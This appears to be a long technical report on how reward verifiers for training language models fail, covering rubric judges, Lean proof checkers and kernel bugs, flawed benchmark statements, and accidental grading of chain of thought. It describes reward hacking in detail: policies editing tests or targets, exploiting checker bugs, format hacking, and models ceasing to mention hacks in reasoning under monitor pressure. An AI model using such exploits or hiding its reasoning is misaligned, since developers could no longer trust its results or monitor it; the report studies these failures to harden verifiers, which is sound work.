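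To examine the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the model it started from. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

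The rubrics put 90.2 percent of their weight on things a response should contain and only 8.6 percent on checking its accuracy or penalizing what it should leave out. During training, the policy met more criteria of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second, while its responses grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. This fits the explanation that the rubrics rewarded adding material, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the weights, and they trained only once in each configuration. The loss of factual accuracy is harder to excuse than the loss of conciseness, which a reader who values thoroughness might accept.

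The panel may have blind spots of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges overlap so much in their errors that together they provide only about two independent votes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less probable the same responses are when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of training. This is consistent with the proof by Moya, Thornley and Lin that training logs can't reveal a verifier's errors, because the proof only rules out a guarantee and the pattern may just happen to hold in these four runs. The measure can't detect what a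 rubric leaves out, since it tracks only how closely the policy follows the rubric.

Rubrics written by models can include criteria that reward the wrong behavior. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests such rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't settle, which an honest response has to admit. Under one generated rubric, a response that confidently gave a probability of 0.0 percent scored 64 points more than the honest one. The judge could not correct this without departing from its instructions.

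### Combining rules and judges

Despite these failures, judges recover many correct answers that rules reject. On VerifyBench, Math-Verify's accuracy was 67 percent, while several judges exceeded 94 percent. However, the benchmark includes free-text answers that a mathematics checker isn't meant to handle. Better recall can also improve the trained policy. On WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify missed more than half of the correct answers, adding General-Verifier raised the policy's GPQA-Diamond score from 41.4 to 45.0 percent.

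Whenever Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a judge, the judge rechecked only the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, as TinyV does for Prime Verifier. This keeps the rules' reliable acceptances and reduces calls to the judge. Rechecking with the original DeepSeek judge added 25.7 percent to training time. Cai and colleagues recheck rejected responses in a similar way, and in one version they use the overturned rejections to estimate the checker's false-negative rate and correct the training updates for it. *Hybrid Reinforcement* instead combines the rule-based verdict with a continuous score from a reward model. Responses with the same verdict can then earn different rewards, so a group in which every response fails may still provide a learning signal.

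Any system that, like TinyV, sends the judge only the answers the rules reject leaves the rules' false positives in place. It also gives little protection against a policy that exploits the judge. A response consisting of a single symbol fails the rules and goes to the judge, which is how R1-Distill-Verifier came to reward it. The choice of judge therefore matters even when it reviews only rejected answers. On the fixed responses from Skywork-OR1, adding R1-Distill-Verifier to Math-Verify raised recall from 87.7 to 93.3 percent but lowered precision from 98.8 to 95.9 percent. Adding the larger xVerify instead raised recall to 95.8 percent, with precision at 98.9 percent.

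## What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker requires the proof in a formal language, so that a program can test every step against fixed rules. It doesn't have to decide, as a model judge does, whether a response is convincing enough to count as right. The best-known checker in AI research is Lean, which is also a programming language. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, that is too much for anyone to read, but the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and announced "full confidence" in it.

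Because Lean checks the reasoning itself, a policy can't pass by reaching a correct answer through unsound steps. But Lean only certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement means the same as the original problem.

### From a problem in words to a checked proof

Suppose the problem is to show that the sum of two even integers is even. In Lean, it could look like this:

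```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces two integers, a and b, and the hypotheses that each is even. The second line gives the conclusion. The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The word `sorry` stands in for the proof, and a prover (a policy that writes formal proofs) has to replace it. Here `exact ha.add hb` is enough, because Mathlib contains a theorem about sums of even numbers.

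Longer proofs rely on tactics, commands that work out some steps automatically. Lean translates the result into a very detailed expression in a minimal logic, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Every step must follow from the hypotheses, definitions, earlier theorems or axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof). Tactics can be large and complicated, but a mistake in one shouldn't produce a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the faulty expression.

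*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the path from a problem to a reported score into five steps: the problem in words, its formal statement, the prover's attempt, the kernel's check and the score. Only the kernel's check provides mathematical certainty. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not the problem in words, so it can't detect a formal statement that mistranslates the problem.

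Many people examine the formal statement of a famous theorem. Before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that the Riemann proof passed on all four. Its statement was a one-line definition already in Mathlib, which Alpöge had not written. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, also passes Lean's check, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians still disagree about whether it answers the original question.

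Most statements in a training set get less attention than this. Language models write many of them, and a statement can compile without errors even if it is a bad translation.

### Statements that don't match their problems

In a 1991 olympiad problem, 997 points lie in a plane and the midpoint of every pair is colored red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. A human reader assumes that the 997 points are distinct, but the first formal version in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, omitted this hypothesis. If all the points are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal theorem is false and has no valid proof.

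The maintainers later added the missing hypothesis and stopped pairing each point with itself, which had turned every original point red. If they had fixed only the first mistake, the theorem would have been true but slightly too easy. For 997 equally spaced points on a line, there are 1,991 red points without the self-pairs and 1,993 with them.

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem cover more cases, so it becomes false or harder to prove, while leaving a condition out of the conclusion makes it easier to prove. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that, for some prime p, a certain group has a particular kind of subgroup. The formal version didn't require p to be prime, so a prover could choose p = 1, which makes the result trivial.

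Auditors can misjudge these effects too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is a linear algebra exercise whose formal version doesn't require a space to be finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the result holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

Hypotheses can also contradict each other. Another CombiBench problem concerns an endless word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. For example, ...ababab... has minimal period 2, because shifting it by two places leaves it unchanged but shifting it by one does not. To express "minimal", the formal statement assumed that no natural number smaller than N is a period. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0 is a period of every word because shifting by 0 places changes nothing. Since the problem also requires N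 to be greater than 2, the statement assumed that 0 is not a period, which no word can satisfy.

A theorem that begins "if these hypotheses hold" is false only if its conclusion fails in some case where they hold. Here the hypotheses are contradictory, so no such case exists and the theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines without addressing the actual problem. The kernel correctly accepted it. The correct statement considers only periods greater than 0, and CombiBench's maintainers have since repaired theirs.

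Natural numbers also cause trouble with subtraction. Lean requires every function to return a value, and no natural number is negative, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. One problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for days t = 1 to 6 and asks when P is 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But if t is a natural number, Lean evaluates 4 − 24 as 0 and gets 180. Since t² is less than 12t on all six days, P is always 180, and the theorem that P equals 160 on day 2 is false. Writing the formula as t² + 180 − 12t would avoid the error on these days, and declaring t as an integer would avoid it altogether. Lean also defines division by zero and the square root of a negative number as 0, which can change the meaning of a statement in the same way.

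### A count of defects in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to search five Lean benchmarks for such defects. When one of these programs finds a risky operation, such as a subtraction of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the operation is safe. If it can't, it reports a finding. Other programs look for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and added axioms. A finding counts as a proven defect if it comes with a mechanical certificate, such as specific numbers that make the theorem false.

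| Benchmark | Versions audited | Problems, all versions | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Dividing the number of findings by the number of problems would not give an error rate. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements in different splits, so the totals count their 74 findings twice, and one FormalMath version is a subset of the other. A single statement can also produce several findings, and some findings are false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labeled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 real.

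Half of the proven defects, 199, are axiom declarations in ProverBench, which are bad practice but don't show that a problem's statement is false. In the full version of FormalMath, the programs proved 141 defects among 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5 percent of its statements have a proven defect. The true share of defective statements could be much higher, because the programs never compare a statement with the problem in words.

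Language models can make that comparison, but not reliably. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87 percent of the errors, but only 30 percent of the errors it reported were real. Sometimes the natural-language problem is itself wrong. One ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the solution to an equation, so even a perfect translation would be false.

These defects can move a prover's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven defects and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. But provers scored lower on ProofNet#, a human-corrected version of ProofNet, because the corrections made some statements harder to prove. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't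 show that the statements are sound.

A false statement should provide no learning signal in training, because every attempt to prove it should fail. But if one rollout got past the checker without a valid proof, it would be the only one to pass and would receive the largest possible advantage.

### Passing without a valid proof

A file can get past the checker by declaring the desired theorem as an axiom, because the kernel will accept a proof that cites it. Unfinished theorems create the same risk, because Lean lets later proofs use a theorem that ends in `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend writing benchmark problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which displays a statement without letting later proofs use it.

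Other proofs rely on a calculation that the kernel hasn't checked. The tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and adds an axiom that asserts the result. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the proof depends on the compiler and on annotations that replace one piece of code with another. Bugs in these have led to proofs of False, a statement that is false by definition and from which any theorem follows.

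Two 2026 formalizations handled native computation differently. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) discloses 1,215 axioms that come from it. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) forbids the tactic that produces such axioms and automatically rejects any theorem that depends on more than the three standard ones. Disclosure may be enough for a reader who can weigh the risk, but a training reward has to either accept such proofs or reject them.

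A policy has also earned passes through a bug in Lean itself. The command `apply?` searches Mathlib for a theorem that could complete a step. In older versions of Lean, leaving this command in a proof could, combined with another error, make Lean stop before sending the theorem to the kernel. Lean reported no error, and the evaluation counted the proof as a success without checking that the kernel had accepted the theorem.

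At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on problems from the Putnam competition. Lean's developers fixed it in a June 2025 release, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0* (2025). Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim. A search command might also be left over from a genuine but unfinished attempt at a proof, and we can't tell from three examples whether training made such leftovers more common.

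### Stricter checkers

In May 2025, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool that would recheck finished proofs, track their axioms and compare them with a reference statement. Lean's developers have since released one called comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that might be deliberately misleading, and includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. It presents comparator as the last of four increasingly strict checks:

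| Check | What it adds | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean reports no errors | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | The imported files and their axioms |
| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs, added axioms and native computation | The honesty of the imported code |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | That no code has changed the meaning of the statement |
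| comparator | Compares the statement with a trusted copy, restricts axioms and can use several kernels | The trusted copy, the tool and its sandbox, and at least one kernel |

To use comparator, an evaluator writes a theorem statement in a trusted file, and the prover submits a second file that repeats the statement and adds a proof. Comparator checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, so the prover can't make the theorem easier by redefining a symbol. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark listed on Reservoir, Lean's package site, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the submission.

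Comparator gives weaker guarantees when the prover has to supply part of the statement. Suppose the prover must decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by filling in an answer and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the prover could fill in the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Reservoir's *Comparator* therefore says that a person or another program must always review such answers.

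An older tool, SafeVerify, also compares a submission with a reference statement and restricts the axioms it can use. According to Reservoir, SafeVerify doesn't protect against code that modifies files during compilation, so users may need a separate sandbox. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a prover that may use `sorry` and `native_decide` while exploring, but its final proof must pass SafeVerify without them.

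Speed matters when training needs millions of verdicts. *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster checker that rejects extra axioms but assumes the kernel has already checked everything loaded into Lean. According to the paper, this is rarely an issue for typical AI-generated proofs. It is a greater concern when the checker supplies a training reward, because a policy that exploited this assumption even once would be rewarded for doing so.

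### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is also software, and in 2026 people used AI models to find several serious bugs in it. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written independently in another programming language. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' explanation that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Comparator didn't prevent this. The developers released a fix within days (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

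In September, they closed off three more ways to prove False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), nanoda had also accepted one of these bogus proofs. The same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean marked a nonsensical proof as correct because of a flaw in a text-handling function outside the kernel.

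The three September routes all required a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger them. This is less certain for a policy under strong optimization, especially if it is allowed to write code that runs inside Lean. Checking each proof with several up-to-date kernels greatly reduces the risk, since a bogus proof has to get past all of them.

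### An audit of model-written verifiers

Some mathematical claims can be checked more simply than with a full proof. To refute "every prime number is odd", a policy only has to name 2, and a short program can confirm that 2 is prime and not odd. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built a training set of 4,707 such tasks. They removed one hypothesis from a true theorem and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a Python verifier for the resulting conjecture. The verifier tests whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining hypotheses and violates the conclusion.

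Because a model wrote the verifiers, Zouak and colleagues audited the verdicts on 177 outputs from trained policies. One of the researchers, who has graduate-level training in the relevant areas, judged each output independently and agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections, or 97.7 percent overall. The policies that produced 146 of the outputs had been trained with reinforcement learning against these verifiers and could have learned to exploit them, but the researchers found no sign of reward hacking.

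They traced none of the four errors to a verifier's code. This is convincing for the two wrong rejections. In one, the instructions described the required format incorrectly. In the other, the conjecture was still true without the missing hypothesis, and the policy had correctly declined to give a counterexample. It is less convincing for the two wrong acceptances. One counterexample contained an invalid algebraic structure, and the other didn't make the conclusion fail, which the verifier was supposed to check.

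The audit is also small. It found two errors in 101 acceptances, but the true share could be about 7 percent. All the outputs came from test problems for which Gemini's own counterexample had passed the verifier. Two-thirds of the reinforcement learning prompts had no such counterexample, so the verifiers for those prompts may be less reliable.

The choice of reward formula changed what the policy learned, even with the same verifiers. Zouak and colleagues trained one set of policies with partial credit for satisfying some of the hypotheses, which made a wrong counterexample more rewarding than none at all. They trained another set with a reward only for making the conclusion fail. On average, the two sets found valid counterexamples for 49 and 46 percent of the test conjectures, respectively. When given true theorems in the same prompt format, however, the policies trained with partial credit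 recognized only 33 percent as true, compared with 66 percent for the others.

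## Inputs that should not affect the reward

Zouak and colleagues deliberately included partial credit in their experiment's reward formula, so anyone who read the formula could see it. Other influences on a reward are accidental. A grader may read text that its developers meant to hide from it, or a test may rely on a file that the policy can edit. Such an input leaks into the reward if changing it changes a response's score without changing whether the response is correct.

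### Changing one input at a time

To test for a leak, an auditor changes one suspect input, leaves correctness alone, and scores both versions. Let x be the prompt, y the part of the response that makes it right or wrong, and z the suspect input. If V is the verifier's reward and z′ is the changed input, then

leak = average of V(x, y, z′) − V(x, y, z)

over many such pairs. A verifier that ignores z gives a difference of zero for every pair. Xin's rewrites applied the same idea to spaces and periods around a correct answer.

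The reward rule in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) is typical of many training setups. A response earns 0.1 for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. It earns another 1 if the answer is correct, but only if the tags are there. Applied to the earlier sum whose correct answer is 79.637, the rule gives these rewards:

| Answer | Without tags | With tags | Difference |
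|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 (right) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 80 (wrong) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a share p of the responses is right, the average difference is 0.1 + p, which is 0.6 for a policy that is right half the time and 0.2 for one that is right one time in ten. Because the average depends on the policy as well as the verifier, an auditor should report the average difference separately for right and wrong responses.

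A difference above zero can be intentional. These developers wanted the tags, and the test only measures how much reward the tags add. An average of zero can hide real changes, because a judge might raise some rewards and lower others by the same amount. The average absolute difference would reveal this. Model judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so an auditor needs to score some unchanged responses twice to measure how much the reward varies by chance.

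### Reasoning that graders were not meant to see

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), for signs of cheating. If a grader penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. In the second case, the model still cheats, but its CoT no longer shows it.

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly during reinforcement learning. In May 2026, it reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had done so in some training runs. In those runs, the language models that scored the trained model's work could also read its reasoning. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found the problem by building an automated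 system to detect it and scanning earlier runs.

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The AI safety group Redwood Research, which had seen a draft, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would have caused on its own.

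Part of that evidence resembles the paired test, with the reasoning as z. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds disagreed with each other about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also found that a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

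Redwood Research, as reviewer, questioned whether the grader comparison could detect a small leak. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3 percent of the time anyway, which would hide a 1 percent effect from the reasoning. To measure more directly how much of the training signal came from the reasoning, Redwood asked for the average difference in reward with and without it, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

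Even a tiny average change in reward could matter if it came from a few large changes. In Redwood Research's example, the policy mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. The policy could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the monitorability score stayed the same. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts, so these mentions would occur in 15 of every million rollouts. The review gives 150 in a million, which is an arithmetic error.

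The error affects the reviewer's next argument, which is that OpenAI's training runs may be so large that even this fraction of one exceeds the training in almost any published study of how reasoning becomes unreliable. With the correct figure, the run would have to be ten times larger for the argument to work. The size of the run is a commercial secret, so outsiders can't check whether it is large enough.

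OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments, and the amounts of grading it tried did not noticeably change the properties it measured. All but one experiment affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. The reviewer found this convincing for properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought rare admissions of bad intent might disappear at a different rate. They put the chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions at about 3 percent. They also noted that the case relies on trusting OpenAI and would not convince someone who suspected selective reporting.

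Anthropic had disclosed a similar error in April 2026, in a risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. A technical fault gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from tasks in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The fault also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the fault significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

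Reward code can receive the reasoning without using it. If the code only compares the cells of a spreadsheet with a reference, the reasoning has no effect on the reward, and training puts no direct pressure on it. But in some cases the fault also exposed the reasoning to preference models, networks that score how good a response seems, and it may well have affected their scores. An auditor could test this by replacing the reasoning in stored episodes, keeping everything else the same, and scoring each episode again. This would measure the pressure on the policy, but not what the policy learned from it.

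The pressure did have a visible effect in one Google training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

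The 61 percent figure measures the model's vocabulary and overstates the fall in openly discussed hacks. The share of hacks that the model mentioned at all fell from 88.8 to 63.6 percent. If the total number of hacks rose by 26 percent, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10 percent, and the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was falling steeply.

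In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made such language disappear in the other run, but much weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, which could have come from the ordinary reward.

Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. All three companies therefore had reasons to keep reasoning away from the reward, but in all three cases the software didn't enforce a separation between the reasoning that the policy writes for itself and the text that the grader scores. Training software can enforce this by removing the reasoning before it calls any reward code, so that developers of individual environments don't have to remember to do it.

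Checking this by reading exactly what the reward code receives takes little effort. If 8 percent of episodes expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 will miss the fault about once in 4,000 times. If 1.5 percent do, as with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a sample of 100 will miss it 22 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 1 percent of the time.

### Rewards for format alone

A verifier has to find the answer before it can check it, so many developers also reward the policy for putting the answer in the right place, for example with 0.1 for using tags and 1 for a correct answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the tag reward can produce advantages as large as the correctness reward does when only the tags vary within a group. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt are wrong and 4 of them have tags, each tagged rollout gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct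 rollout in a group with 4 passes.

The tags matter much less once one of the rollouts is correct. Suppose one rollout is right and tagged, seven are wrong and tagged, and eight are wrong and untagged. The correct one gets an advantage of 3.81, the tagged wrong ones get −0.05, and the untagged ones get −0.43. But on prompts that the policy can't yet solve, the tags supply the entire training signal.

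One researcher tested the extreme case by training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 school word problems, rewarding it only for putting the final answer in tags. Accuracy fell from 22.8 to 2.5 percent, mostly in the first 20 steps. The reward did not reveal this, because compliance with the format rose from 43.8 to 100 percent.

The researcher also trained the model on accuracy alone, using a lenient rule for finding the answer. Accuracy rose from 25.8 to 33.5 percent, but compliance with the format fell from 39.0 to 6.2 percent. A combined reward, weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, improved both, with accuracy reaching 32.5 percent and compliance 83.8 percent. These were single runs on a very small model. The accuracy figures also rely on the last number in each response, which isn't always the answer, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

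An automated search can also produce rewards for format. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that three of the five best reward functions its search discovered count structural features of the reasoning without checking the answer. The most aggressive gives 3.0 for reasoning with at least three lines. Adding line breaks to a one-line argument would earn the full amount, so the paired test gives a leak of 3.0 whether the answer is right or wrong. The paper identifies this reward as an obvious target for padding. The search may have favored it because longer working often accompanies correct answers, but that correlation can break once a policy is rewarded for the lines themselves.

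The same paper shows how much a strict format can distort measured accuracy. It scored trained policies once with the required answer tag and once with a more flexible rule. The flexible rule raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points for five policies trained with large combinations of rewards, but by 9.2 points for a policy trained with three rewards, because many of that policy's correct answers were in the wrong tag.

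A policy can also learn to use one answer format for every task. In *RLAR* (2026), three Qwen3-8B policies, each trained with a different classifier-style reward model, scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The instructions asked for four hash signs before the answer on GSM8K and a box around the answer on another mathematics benchmark, but the policies used the box for both. *RLAR* calls this format hacking. The score shows that the policies ignored an instruction that the reward models had failed to enforce. It is poor evidence about their arithmetic, because the benchmark's parser looked for hash signs.

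In these cases, the verifier didn't separate finding an answer from judging it. A developer can log separate scores for format and correctness, and check accuracy with a second extraction rule that doesn't require the format. These checks would have exposed the collapse in the half-billion-parameter model within 20 steps and shown whether the policies in *RLAR* could still do the sums.

Some developers don't reward format separately. *InftyThink+* (2026) describes a model that reasons in rounds, where a parser extracts a summary from each response to build the next prompt. A badly formatted response breaks the chain, so the model never reaches an answer and receives little or no reward. The paper argues that a separate format reward would be largely redundant and might encourage the policy to match a template instead of reasoning better. This works if the policy already gets the format right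 some of the time. If it almost never does, many groups of responses will provide no learning signal. A small format reward early in training would help, and the developer could remove it later.

### Tests and answers within the policy's reach

When a policy writes code, that code can change the evidence the verifier uses to score it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built an environment called djinn to study this and other flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Some exploits are as simple as adding a particular string in a comment, much like the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. Each type has its own exploitable verifier, which is compared with a secure one. The difference between their rewards shows how much a policy gains from the flaws.

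In one of the harder types, the verifier computes the expected output from the same inputs that it gave to the submitted code. Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers. If the submitted code empties the list and returns 0, the verifier also gets 0 when it adds up the list, so it passes the response. The comparison works as intended, but the verifier needed its own copy of the inputs that the submitted code could not access.

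EleutherAI had trouble getting policies to learn these exploits, even with disguised hints in the problem descriptions. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one published example, the gap between the two rewards grew five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier had too few tests to catch, so the reward gap measures false positives in general and can't identify their cause.

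EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 percent. Therefore, even if one policy leaves a verifier's flaw alone, a different policy trained against the same verifier may exploit it.

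*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy edit the test. Each task is a number puzzle in which the policy must use every given number once to reach a target. For example, it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 by writing 3 × 5 + 7. The policy receives a problem file, which contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a test file that checks the expression. It can rewrite both files, and it earns the reward if its version of the test passes.

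A policy can pass the editable test by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers or the target, or by making the test accept anything. Khalifa and colleagues also computed a true reward, which the policy never received in training, by checking the expression against the original numbers and target. A rollout is a hack if it passes the editable test but fails this check. The check uses trusted copies of the problem and the rules, which keeps it separate from anything the policy can change. It takes almost no compute, so a developer with this environment could train on the true reward instead.

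When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the editable test, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which uses the same environment, a policy trained only on this reward quickly learned to modify the test file. If a policy doesn't exploit an editable test in one experiment, that is weak evidence that a policy won't exploit it in the next.

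Many developers first train a policy to imitate solutions from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these were hacks, usually on problems where o4-mini had failed to find a real solution. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the same editable test.

After imitating this data, the models that had previously resisted still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then brought out the behavior in most of them, often within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3 percent of the puzzles when it always chose its most probable next word. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

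Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of the bad examples by building sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. Sets with more hacks led to earlier hacking in all three models and a higher final rate in two of them. They conclude that the share of hacks matters, rather than the number, but the experiment can't separate the two because every set was the same size, so the number of hacks rose with the share.

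A comparison across their experiments supports the conclusion better. Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80 percent of the time after training on 2,000 solutions that included 100 hacks, but less than 20 percent of the time after training on 15,599 solutions that included nearly twice as many hacks. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the total amount of training.

The imitation data also seems to have determined which file the policy attacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, never touched the test file and always changed the target in the problem file to one it could reach. If a developer had watched the first model and protected only the test file, all of the second model's hacks would still have worked.

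*Right in the Right Way* instead adds a reward from a second model that learns to distinguish human demonstrations from the policy's outputs. The paper's hypothesis is that this counters hacking because, once hacks become common, the second model recognizes them as typical of the policy and lowers their reward. The method could be useful where nobody can compute the true reward, but in Countdown-Code a read-only copy of both files would be simpler and more reliable.

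A policy can also gain reward from material it only reads. For example, the projects behind SWE-bench's tasks have published their fixes. If a task's environment includes the project's later history, or lets the policy search the web, the policy may be able to find the reference patch and copy it. In both cases, nothing separates the material needed for the task from the material that records its answer.

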